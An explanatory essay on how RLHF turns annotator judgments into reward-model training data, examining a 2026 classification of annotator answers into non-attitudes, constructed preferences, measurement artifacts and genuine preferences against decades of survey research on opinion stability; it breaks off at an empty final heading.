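# When Human Feedback Is Not a Preference: Non-Attitudes, Constructed Preferences and Measurement Artifacts

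## How human judgments become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a tone that suits the question. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

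All of this assumes that a person who picks answer A over answer B prefers A. But survey researchers and psychologists have found for some sixty years that people sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion only because somebody asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied that research to RLHF and sorted people's answers into four kinds, only one of which is a preference in the full sense. Anyone who trains a model on such answers needs to know whether the four kinds can be told apart in real data, and whether each needs its own treatment before training.

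### From a judgment to a score

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the internet. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for turning this model into one that answers. Developers first train the model on many questions with good answers, until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect human judgments and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to train the language model. OpenAI established this procedure in 2022 with InstructGPT, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

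Annotators supply these judgments by comparing or rating model answers, either for pay or as participants in a study. Typically an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks a point on a scale. On a five-point scale, the ends mean that A or B is much better, and the middle is a tie. An eight-point scale has no middle, so the annotator has to lean one way. Developers who collect these finer ratings still tend to reduce them to a choice of A or B before fitting the reward model, as Lambert notes, so a slight leaning counts as much as a firm conviction.

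An annotator can also rate a single answer from 1 to 5, and the developer can later pair a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Users of chat applications can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and occasionally they see two answers and choose the better one. Comparison remains the usual form for training, partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

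To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then d is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so annotators should choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figure. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

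Fitting estimates the scores from the recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A in this comparison, the best-fitting difference between the two scores would be almost exactly 1.

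Lambert states the formula's premise, which is that every item has a hidden strength and people's choices reflect it with some noise. The arithmetic does not test that premise. A vote of 73 to 27 yields the same difference in strength whether 73 people liked A and 27 liked B, or 46 liked A and the other 54 had no view and split evenly.

No annotators take part in the last step. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so optimising too hard against it can raise the score while the answers get worse. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps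 the model closer to its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the annotators' pairwise judgments, so any doubt about those judgments applies to it too.

### Where people still judge

A growing part of training no longer requires human opinions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. Lambert's survey of training recipes shows the shift. In 2024, Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million preference pairs, then briefly with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, centred on verifiable rewards, though the final stage still combined them with reward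 models for general preferences.

Where no such check exists, developers rely on judgment. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert compares two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and no test suite can determine which is better. A person or another AI model can judge them. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgment costs under a cent. AI judges also grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. This extends automatic scoring to tasks such as long-form writing and research.

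The companies still pay people to judge. Anthropic states in its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials used in post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. Human choices can also enter training after a model's release. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that lets customers adjust a Gemini model on their own pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers.

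Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. According to Lambert, AI-written material has largely replaced human writing in the question-and-answer examples of the first step. Academic studies find that AI preference judgments do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

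In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still build the benchmarks and supply the labels that count as correct. On Arena, a public site, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that preference data may matter less as verifiable rewards and synthetic supervision spread, but they argue that it remains central in safety training, personalization and evaluation. Anthropic's list of tasks supports this, at least for safety.

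Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. Noise means scatter that averages out over many judgments, and bias means error in a constant direction, which more data will not remove. The rule is sensible if annotators' errors scatter around a preference they hold, but much less reassuring if a phrase in the instructions pushes most of them in the same direction, or if many had no preference at all.

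### Three assumptions

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the process assumes that each annotator has a preference about the answer in question, that the annotation task captures this preference, and that combining annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree.

These assumptions are reasonable when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, when their views persist over time and across settings, and when the interface records those views accurately. Many everyday comparisons probably meet these conditions. If one answer's code works and the other's crashes, most competent annotators have a preference and the task will record it. The assumptions are more likely to fail on questions of value or taste, such as whether a reply on a political topic is neutral or merely evasive.

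Critics first challenged the assumptions over their treatment of disagreement. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts agreement between people and the reward models of that time at roughly 60 to 75%. Developers commonly treated such disagreement as error, training the reward model on the majority's choice and removing or down-weighting the items on which annotators split most. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to respect the fact that people hold different values, objected that a minority answer may be as considered as a majority one. They have proposed training a separate reward model for each person or group, predicting a range of scores instead of one, and presenting the trade-offs openly.

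Those proposals change how developers combine or represent answers, so they address only the third assumption. They still rely on the other two, because they need each answer to be the annotator's own view. Suppose one annotator approves of a chatbot's refusal to take sides on gun control and a second disapproves. Majority voting over a larger group would overrule one of them, while a personalized system would keep both views and serve each annotator accordingly. But if the second annotator had never considered whether chatbots should take sides and clicked just to get on with the job, the personalized system would keep acting on an answer that didn't reflect a view.

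Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from this that the validity of the measurement comes logically before any question of aggregation. This seems right, since a rule for combining preferences needs preferences as inputs. Their complaint that the field has made "almost no effort" to ask what the answers are goes too far. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick had already listed as the first two assumptions behind RLHF that human preferences exist and that they can be measured, and had asked whether repetitive labelling shifts the labeller's preferences. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and judged it unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective preferences and values. Ghafouri and colleagues' 2026 paper adds a proposal for examining each answer to decide which assumption has failed.

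### Reliability and validity

Examining answers this way requires two ideas from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its user intends to measure. People often confuse the two, but annotations can be reliable without being valid at all.

One of Lambert's sample prompts comes from a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Suppose an annotator is told to choose the more helpful of two replies to it. One is calm and kind and suggests a single practice run, and the other lists a dozen facts about public speaking. This annotator, like one whom Ghafouri and colleagues describe, always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and so picks the facts. A month later the developer presents the same pair in reverse order, and the annotator picks the facts again. The developer wanted to know which reply would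 leave a frightened person better able to cope, and the annotator's answers, though perfectly reliable, give no information about that. Repeating the question will never expose the problem. The developer would have to ask annotators how they understand "helpful", or look for groups of annotators whose answers differ in a way that suggests different readings.

Poor reliability is a different problem. If an annotator rates the same reply 10 on one day and 90 on another, a single rating from that annotator is weak evidence of anything. Researchers can't identify the cause from the instability alone, because the annotator may have no opinion, may have weighed different things on the two days, or may have misread the scale.

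Ghafouri and colleagues try to separate such cases by classifying annotators' answers. A *genuine preference* reflects what the annotator values and remains stable across equivalent versions of the question, although it may vary moderately if the annotator has not fully settled it. A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone with no opinion on the matter gives because the task requires one. A *constructed preference* is a judgment that the annotator forms while answering, based on whatever considerations the question makes prominent. A *measurement artifact* is an answer caused by a flawed task or scale, or by the annotator's misreading or inattention. The choice of the dozen facts fits both the first and last categories, because the annotator had a stable preference for informative replies but read the question in a way the developer never intended.

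## Four kinds of answer: the classification and its theory

For each kind of answer, Ghafouri and colleagues give a sign that developers can use to recognise it and a way to handle it before training. They also grade the answers by signal, meaning how much a developer can learn from each one about what the annotator values.

| Kind of answer | What it is | Signal | Diagnostic sign | Proposed handling |
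|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | None | Low test-retest agreement; extreme variation on content that offers no plausible basis for a preference | Exclude, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator puts a judgment together on the spot from whatever stands out | Weak | Framing sensitivity: a change of wording changes the judgment of equivalent content | Improve the elicitation; interpret with caution |
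| Measurement artifact | The answer comes from a failure of the measurement | None | Illogical ratings of unambiguous content, or questions that work differently in different groups | Fix the question or scale, or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the annotator's values or tastes, which may not be fully settled | Full | Stability over time and across equivalent wordings; if unsettled, moderate differences between moderate scores | Use for training, with methods that respect disagreement |

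The signs work as a series of tests. An answer that changes when the same question is asked again counts as a non-attitude, one that changes with the wording counts as a constructed preference, and an illogical rating counts as a measurement artifact. Answers that pass all the tests go into training. Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they accept that one answer can show features of several kinds. An answer is labelled by its main fault, and someone has to judge which fault that is.

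"Measurement artifact" covers two quite different faults. One is the annotator's failure to do the task. In an example from the paper, a chatbot just repeated the user's question, and the same annotator rated this non-answer 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The annotator had probably not read it when giving the 47. A retest catches such carelessness, but a developer who looked only at the instability would classify the rating as a non-attitude. The developer would have to read the chatbot's response to see that it had plainly failed and that 47 was a mistake.

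The other fault is reading the question differently, as the annotator does who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that no consistency test will catch this annotator. They recommend interviews and differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether members of different groups who answer alike overall still differ on a particular item.

A developer who ran only the consistency tests would therefore classify every stable misreading as a genuine preference. A signal grade of "none" doesn't fit this case, since the answers carry plenty of information about a quality the developer didn't ask about. Screening annotators makes sense when they don't read the replies, but here it would remove a careful worker because the developer used a vague word.

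### What people bring to a question

The idea of a constructed preference comes from psychological research on decisions. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review of that research, opens with a comparison to three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Similarly, people might perceive their own values and report them with some error, as they would a body temperature. They might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, or they might produce them while answering.

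The Bradley-Terry model fits the first umpire's view, since it assumes a hidden strength that people report with noise. Slovic judged the evidence most compatible with the last umpire's, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

A person's choices reveal a consistent ranking only if two principles hold. Description invariance means that the ranking does not depend on how the options are described, and procedure invariance means that it does not depend on the method used to elicit it. Weight satisfies procedure invariance, since a pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order, but preferences often violate it. In experiments that Slovic reviews, most people who chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win still set a higher selling price on the second bet, and some kept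 to this pattern even when it cost them money.

A constructed preference can be consistent, because someone who constructs it the same way each time will reach the same result. Inconsistency may appear only when the format changes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite these reversals, but none of their consistency tests compares a choice between two answers with separate ratings of the same answers. This seems a real gap, because developers collect both forms of feedback and treat them as interchangeable.

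In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who had worked with Slovic, asked what people have in mind before anyone questions them. At one extreme, people hold articulated values that already cover the specific question, and at the other they have only basic values and must work out what those imply. Many cases lie in between. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people have to build specific preferences out of more basic values because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation.

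An annotator who has never considered whether chatbots should take sides on gun control may still care a good deal about fairness and candour. Asked to judge a chatbot's refusal to take a side, the annotator might condemn it as evasive or approve of it as even-handed, depending on which value comes to mind. In Fischhoff's scheme, the annotator has basic values but no articulated one. In the newer classification, the answer is a constructed preference with a weak signal. The two descriptions agree, but Fischhoff's explains why there is any signal. The answer draws on values the person holds, even if it would draw on different ones another day.

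The two schemes also classify different things. Fischhoff's classifies the relation between a person and a topic, and a researcher could apply it before collecting any data by asking how familiar the participants are with the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues start from recorded answers and try to infer what produced them, which is harder because a single click may have several explanations.

In *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, Fischhoff (2005) later divided valuation into four steps: specifying the question, understanding its terms, articulating a value for that specific question out of more general ones, and expressing the value in public form. These steps help locate a fault. The annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" has misunderstood the term, or the developer specified it badly. The gun-control annotator has trouble articulating a value. Someone who knows that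 a reply is fairly good but not whether "fairly good" means 60 or 85 has trouble only expressing the value. The classification has no separate category for this last case.

If people construct their answers, it is also less clear what a better question would achieve. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps to build a set of values instead of finding an existing one. They propose a "building code" of guidelines for doing this well, which has to suit the purpose. On this view, "Improve the elicitation", the handling in the table, could mean helping the annotator weigh everything relevant. It could not mean wording the question neutrally enough to reveal the true answer, because there may be no such answer until the annotator has done the weighing.

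### The formal version

Ghafouri and colleagues also state their scheme in symbols. For annotator a and item x, such as a pair of replies A and B, θ(a, x) is the hidden preference. It is 1 if the annotator prefers A, 0 if the annotator prefers B, and ∅ if the annotator has no preference. The recorded answer is r(a, x, c), where c is the condition, such as the time, the wording, the order of the replies or the instructions.

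Developers usually see one answer under one condition. If the answer is a vote for A, θ may be 1, θ may be ∅ and the annotator picked something just to finish the task, or θ may be 0 and the condition led the annotator to vote against their preference. One answer is not enough to tell these cases apart. The proposed solution is to ask again under a condition c₂ that differs from c₁ in some way that should not matter. If a preference exists, the two answers should agree with probability close to 1.

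They define four measures for each annotator. In the formulas below, 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, Σ adds these values over the items tested, and n is the number of those items. Each of the first three measures is the share of items on which the two answers match.

| Measure | Formula | What differs between the two answers | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
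| Temporal consistency | (1/n) Σ 1[r(a, x, c₁) = r(a, x, c₂)] | Only the time | Non-attitudes |
| Framing consistency | (1/n) Σ 1[r(a, x, c₁) = r(a, x, c₂)] | Only the wording | Constructed preferences |
| Order consistency | (1/n) Σ 1[r(a, x, c₁) = r(a, x, c₂)] | Only the order of A and B | Satisficing, or reliance on whichever reply came first |
| Cross-item consistency | Corr(r(a, x), r(a, x′)) | The items x and x′, which concern the same value | Non-attitudes, or genuine preferences that are not yet settled |

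Suppose an annotator compares 20 pairs of replies, then compares the same pairs again two weeks later. If 17 choices match, temporal consistency is 17/20, or 0.85. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 0.5, so Ghafouri and colleagues treat a score near 0.5 as a sign that the annotator is probably producing non-attitudes.

Few people would give exactly 72 twice, so two ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 count as matching if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 15 points. An annotator who picked numbers at random from the whole scale would then match about 28% of the time, not 50%. An annotator who rated every reply between 45 and 60 without reading any of them would match every time. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence unless the annotator's ratings also distinguish good replies from bad ones.

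The order measure also requires the developer to record which reply the annotator chose, rather than its position. An annotator who always clicks the reply on the left will choose A before the swap and B after it, so their consistency is correctly scored as zero. If the developer recorded "left" both times, it would be scored as perfect. The same annotator would have perfect temporal consistency if the replies stayed in place, so a retest alone would not reveal that they have no preferences.

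Cross-item consistency has a more basic problem, because the formula gives the same result for everybody. For one annotator and two items, the correlation taken over both orderings of the pair is always −1, whether the annotator rates the items 10 and 90 or 60 and 61. With n items, the correlation taken over all pairs of different items is always −1/(n − 1), provided the ratings are not all equal. The idea behind the measure is sound, since somebody who values candour in one conversation should tend to value it in another. To test it, a researcher would have to pair each item with another that raises the same issue to the same degree, and then correlate the two lists of ratings.

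The notation has no symbol for a tie, so an annotator who has weighed both replies and found them equally good must count as either preferring one or having no preference. Under the notation, an existing preference should also produce nearly identical answers every time, although in the table a genuine preference can vary while it is unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the notation as capturing only the core distinction between present and absent preferences. Constructed and unsettled preferences have no hidden state of their own and appear only as different patterns of inconsistency.

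### Where the kinds run together

The theory behind constructed preferences predicts failures on both retests and rewordings, although in principle a failed retest indicates a non-attitude and a failed rewording indicates a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold a range of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever are prominent at the time. New wording can change which ones are prominent, but so can the morning's news. The researchers themselves found what they call constructed preferences in repeated ratings of identical content.

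They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce the same behaviour, and that repeated items alone cannot distinguish them. To separate the two, they look at the content and ask whether they can think of any reasonable preference somebody might hold about it. If they cannot, and the reply is plainly good or plainly bad, they treat large swings in the ratings as non-attitudes. If several legitimate considerations conflict, as when a neutral reply might be balanced or evasive, they treat the swings as constructed preferences.

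This rule departs from the term's original use. Philip Converse, the political scientist who introduced non-attitudes in 1964, studied policy questions remote from most people's lives, on which many interviewees seemed to have no view. In his sense, the person answering lacks an opinion, even though the question is substantive and an economist or an activist might hold firm opinions on it.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the label mainly to content that hardly anyone could have much of an opinion about. Every non-attitude they identified in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, involved a pleasantry, such as a greeting or thanks, or a factual question. In their leading example, an annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

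This annotator may have had an attitude. Most people would probably say that the greeting was fine, but they have no reason to score "fine" as 50 rather than 100, particularly when the other replies on the screen are just as adequate. In Fischhoff's terms, the annotator may have had a value but been unable to express it on the scale, which would make the answer a measurement artifact. The paper's practical advice fits this reading. If developers must collect judgments of generic content, it recommends asking whether a reply is acceptable or unacceptable instead of using a fine scale. That would be useful only if annotators had a view about acceptability.

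The rule also misclassifies the people Converse had in mind. Suppose an annotator with no view on chatbots and gun control rates the same refusal 20 one day and 80 the next. The rule classifies these ratings as a constructed preference because the content is controversial and a preference about it is plausible. But the content can only show whether people in general might hold a view, not whether this annotator does.

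One example shows how far the labels depend on this judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that in safety testing, annotators without the relevant expertise may produce non-attitudes when they rate the danger of technical material about nuclear reactors. An annotator in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Yet Ghafouri and colleagues classified these answers as a constructed preference. The ratings could have come from an annotator who was worried by "ignoring alarms" but not by "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", or from one who understood neither request and guessed.

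The distinction is still meaningful, because a person who draws on real but competing values differs from a person who has nothing to draw on. An interviewer who asked both for their reasons would probably notice the difference, but a developer who has only the ratings and the content will often be guessing. Careless and careful annotators are somewhat easier to tell apart, because researchers can check a rating against an obvious failure, such as a response that repeats the question.

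### From separate types to degrees of signal

The first version of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper sorted answers into genuine preferences and three other separate types. The second version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), places the types on a spectrum by how strongly they signal what the annotator values. A non-attitude gives no signal, a constructed preference gives a weak one, and a settled preference gives a strong one.

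The change makes the classification easier to defend because it no longer requires a sharp line between an annotator who has half thought through gun control and one who first considered it that morning. It also fits Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that inconsistency varied continuously across PluriHarms annotators, rather than dividing them into a reliable group and an unreliable one. And it sensibly gives some value to constructed preferences, such as an answer assembled on the spot from a person's real concern for fairness, but less than to an answer the person would give again next week.

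A single spectrum of signal still has no fixed place for the divergent reading, because its position depends on what the developer wanted to measure. Separate scales for reliability and validity would work better here.

The change also makes the four names harder to justify. If the kinds differ only in degree, a statistician may reasonably object that a model with a few continuous quantities could describe the same answers.

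### One model instead of four kinds

The natural candidate is a random utility model, in which each person has a stable average preference and every choice adds some random variation to it. Bradley-Terry is already a simple model of this type. It treats all annotators alike, but nothing prevents a developer from adding terms for the annotator, the item and the condition. One version would be:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = s·d + b

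Here d is how much more the annotator values A than B on this item, s is how closely the annotator's choices follow those values, and b is the effect of the wording or order. If s·d = 1 and b = 0, the annotator chooses A about 73% of the time. Wording that makes b = 1 raises this to about 88%, and wording that makes b = −1 lowers it to 50%.

All four kinds of answer have a counterpart in this model. For a non-attitude, s·d is near zero and the choice is a coin toss, apart from any push. For a constructed preference, b is large compared with s·d and changes with the condition. For a settled preference, s·d is large and b hardly affects the choice. A careless annotator has a small s on everything, and annotators who read the question differently have different values of d. On this view, the classification only names regions of a continuous space, and developers would do better to estimate the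 quantities and let the reward model use them.

The model can also reproduce the retest results that supposedly reveal non-attitudes. One hypothetical annotator has firm preferences on 60 of 100 items and tosses a coin on the other 40. On a retest, the 60 firm answers match and so do about half of the others, for a total of about 80 matches. A second annotator has a mild preference on every item, chooses the favoured reply about 89% of the time, and also produces about 80 matches. A third round of questions would not distinguish them, because each would give the same answer all three times on about 70 items. They begin to differ only with a fourth round, after which the coin-tosser would be split two against two on about 15 items and the other annotator on about 6. Few developers will pay for four rounds, and a random utility model with item effects could fit either annotator.

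Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection that developers could extend their noise models to cover these cases. But they reply that the errors are systematic, following surface features and the design of the task, so averaging does not remove them. A noise model would need explicit terms for these errors, and behavioural science can suggest which terms to include. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that their own assumptions are weaker, because they need only suppose that non-attitudes sometimes occur, whereas treating every answer as valid requires that these well-documented effects be absent.

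The reply succeeds against the model that developers ordinarily use, which has no term for wording or order and so treats any effect they have as a difference between the answers. It has little force against the extended model, because b is the kind of systematic term its proponents ask for. Defenders of the extended model also don't have to assume that every answer is valid, since they can estimate the sizes of s·d and b from the data.

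The extended model cannot determine which part of z is the preference. Suppose an annotator chooses A 88% of the time under one wording and 50% under another. These choices fit a preference of 1 that the first wording raises by 1 and the second lowers by 1. They fit equally well with a preference of 2 that the first wording measures accurately and the second lowers by 2. The choices determine the gap between the two wordings but not which wording is neutral. Slovic similarly notes that when people's prices for gambles disagree with their choices, calling a bet "overpriced" does not mean that the choice shows the true preference. Someone has to decide on other grounds which question to trust more.

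The model also fails to distinguish indifference from having no view. When s·d is zero, the annotator may have compared the two replies and found them equally good, or may have had no view of either. Both produce a coin toss, but they should affect training differently. In the earlier vote of 73 to 27, 46 people liked A and the other 54 split evenly. If those 54 judged the replies equal, their votes are evidence that A is only somewhat better, and the developer should keep them. If they had no view, the developer should drop their votes, which leaves 46 unanimous votes for A. The classification at least prompts the developer to ask which case applies, though its notation has no symbol for a tie. The developer can't tell the cases apart from the choices alone under either approach, but annotators could report the difference on a form that offered "equally good" and "cannot judge" as separate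 options.

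## Asking the same question twice

Ghafouri and colleagues use retests to look for non-attitudes, because a person with no opinion has nothing to keep their two answers consistent. In 1964, Converse reasoned the same way about American voters, and political scientists still disagree about how to interpret his figures. Their disagreement matters here because a recent retest of chatbot comparisons produced a similar figure.

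### Converse's panel

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers read out policy statements, such as that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and people chose from five answers ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The interviewers also told people that they didn't need to have an opinion on everything, so anyone who answered could easily have declined.

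Only about 13 in 20 people took the same side of a typical question in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by guessing. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, reports correlations between interviews of 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means the two sets of answers had no connection and 1 means they lined up perfectly. The same people gave far steadier answers about which party they supported, so they were not simply answering carelessly.

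Converse did not think the respondents had changed their minds, because overall opinion had barely moved. Thousands of conversions in one direction would have had to cancel out thousands in the other. Real changes also accumulate over time. If one person in ten switched sides in each two-year interval, 90% of answers would match after two years but only 82% after four. Yet the answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 as well as the answers from 1958 did, as they would if much of the movement were random.

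Converse therefore proposed what he called a "black and white" model, which he returned to in a 1970 paper. In this model, some people hold a fixed view on an issue and always report it, while everyone else answers at random each time. Anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. Those who stayed on the same side include both people with fixed views and people who gave the same answer twice by chance, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should correlate moderately.

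On the question about electric power and housing, the model predicted a correlation of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the others. The actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this issue. His other questions fit the model less well, which he attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

Converse also picked out people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that subject were much steadier, approaching the stability of party loyalty. This is better evidence than the model's close fit, because everybody heard the same wording, so the difference must have come at least partly from the people. His comparison with politicians is weaker evidence. He supposed that 18 in 20 members of Congress would repeat their answers, but as Smith points out, Converse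 had no repeated interviews with them.

Smith also found it unclear how little meaning an answer had to have to count as a non-attitude. Converse's descriptions covered people who had no idea what the question was about, but apparently also people who understood it and formed a sincere opinion on the spot. In the newer classification, the second group's answers are constructed preferences. So even in its original form, the retest did not separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues want to treat differently.

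### Poor questions

Several researchers reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions for the inconsistent answers. Christopher Achen concluded in 1975, as quoted by Smith, that "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". On this view, people have stable attitudes, but a vague statement about "things like electric power" leaves them unsure which answer matches their attitude, so they choose differently each time.

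The equal correlations that led Converse to infer random answering fit this account just as well. Suppose that everybody's attitude is fixed, that real differences in attitude make up 40% of the variation in answers, and that independent error makes up the rest. The answers will then correlate at 0.4 over both two years and four. Correcting for the error means dividing the observed correlation by the share of real variation, and 0.4 divided by 0.4 is 1. After the correction, the same data that suggested widespread guessing suggest completely stable attitudes.

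Converse replied that the same team had written questions that worked well on other subjects. He also asked how a question could be perfectly reliable for one set of people and useless for another if the wording was at fault. That argument holds only if people divide into two such sets, which was the point in dispute. Smith reports that Robert Erikson reanalyzed the data in 1979 and rejected the black-and-white model in its literal form.

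A later version of the reply relies on asking many questions about the same subject. If each question has its own error, averaging the answers should largely cancel those errors. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) takes this approach and argues that stable opinions are common, at least on broad areas of policy. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which analyses panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, also finds surprisingly stable preferences after separating people's attitudes from the peculiarities of each question.

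The gain from averaging can be large. If T is the variance of people's real attitudes, E is the variance of the error and n is the number of questions, the reliability of the average is:

T / (T + E/n)

With T at 0.4 and E at 0.6, reliability is 0.4 for a single question and 0.87 for an average of ten.

But a stable average does not show that people had opinions on the individual questions. Suppose that on each of ten questions, a different 40% of people hold a fixed view that follows from their general outlook, and the other 60% answer by tossing a coin. Answers to any one question will correlate at 0.4 between interviews, but the ten-question averages will correlate at about 0.75, even though 60% of the answers are coin tosses. Averaging brings out the general outlook whether the noise comes from vague wording or from people who have no opinion.

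Fitting a reward model to thousands of comparisons has some of the same effect as averaging. If annotators generally favour candid replies, the model can learn that from noisy judgments, so long as the noise is independent. Averaging helps much less when a developer needs to know what people think of one particular reply, such as a refusal to discuss gun control.

Researchers can also estimate several sources of error at once. Zheng (2024), in *Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors*, did so with five rounds of interviews with college students between 1996 and 2000, using a method called generalizability theory. In simplified notation, its formula for reliability is:

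P / (P + I/n + O/m + R/(n·m))

Here P is the variance due to lasting differences between people, I is the variance due to each person's reactions to particular questions, O is the variance due to how people felt on a given occasion, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher asks n questions on m occasions.

Repeating a question can improve reliability less than asking different questions. If P and I are both 1, O is 0.2 and R is 2, the formula gives a reliability of 0.24 for one question asked once. Asking ten different questions once each raises it to 0.67, while asking one question ten times raises it only to 0.45. Repetition helps less because a person's peculiar reaction to the question, such as an annotator reading "helpful" as "informative", recurs every time.

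Zheng found that white students' answers were more reliable than those of Latino and Asian American students, for whom extra rounds of interviews also helped less. Reliability is the share of variation in answers that comes from real differences between people, and Latino students' real views differed less from one another because they mostly leaned towards the Democratic Party. Lower reliability therefore doesn't show that a group has fewer opinions. If the error variance is 1, a group whose real views have a variance of 4 has a reliability of 0.8, while a more united group with a variance of 1 has a reliability of 0.5, even though individuals in both groups may be equally steady. For the same reason, annotators who rate a set of almost equally good replies will produce a low retest correlation even if each of them is quite consistent.

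### Mixed feelings

Neither camp explained very well what happens when someone answers a survey question. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) objected that "measurement error" was little more than a name for what researchers had failed to explain, which by most estimates was at least half of the variation in answers. They also thought Converse's model was an extreme claim, suited only to very abstract issues.

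Their own evidence of instability came from a 1980 panel. When interviewers repeated questions after six months, 45 to 55% of people gave the same answer, compared with about 30% expected by chance. One question asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia or be tougher. About half the answers changed, but only 13% of people switched sides. Most of the other changes were into or out of the middle position or "unsure". Among people who took a side both times, about three-quarters took the same one. The amount of instability depends a good deal on whether a researcher counts moves to or from the middle as changes.

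Zaller and Feldman argue instead that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues, so a later interview can bring a different set of reasons to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this theory of considerations.

The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed a man she calls Vincent Sartori, who could not decide whether the government should guarantee people's incomes. He thought that most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. On a survey form, his answers might have looked like guesses. In conversation he plainly had opinions, but they conflicted.

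On this account, instability comes in degrees. Suppose a man has eight considerations in favour of a policy and two against, and answers from whichever one occurs to him first. He will be in favour 80% of the time, so two of his answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. The probability would be 0.5 if he guessed at random and 1 if he had a fixed answer.

### What 68% agreement can mean

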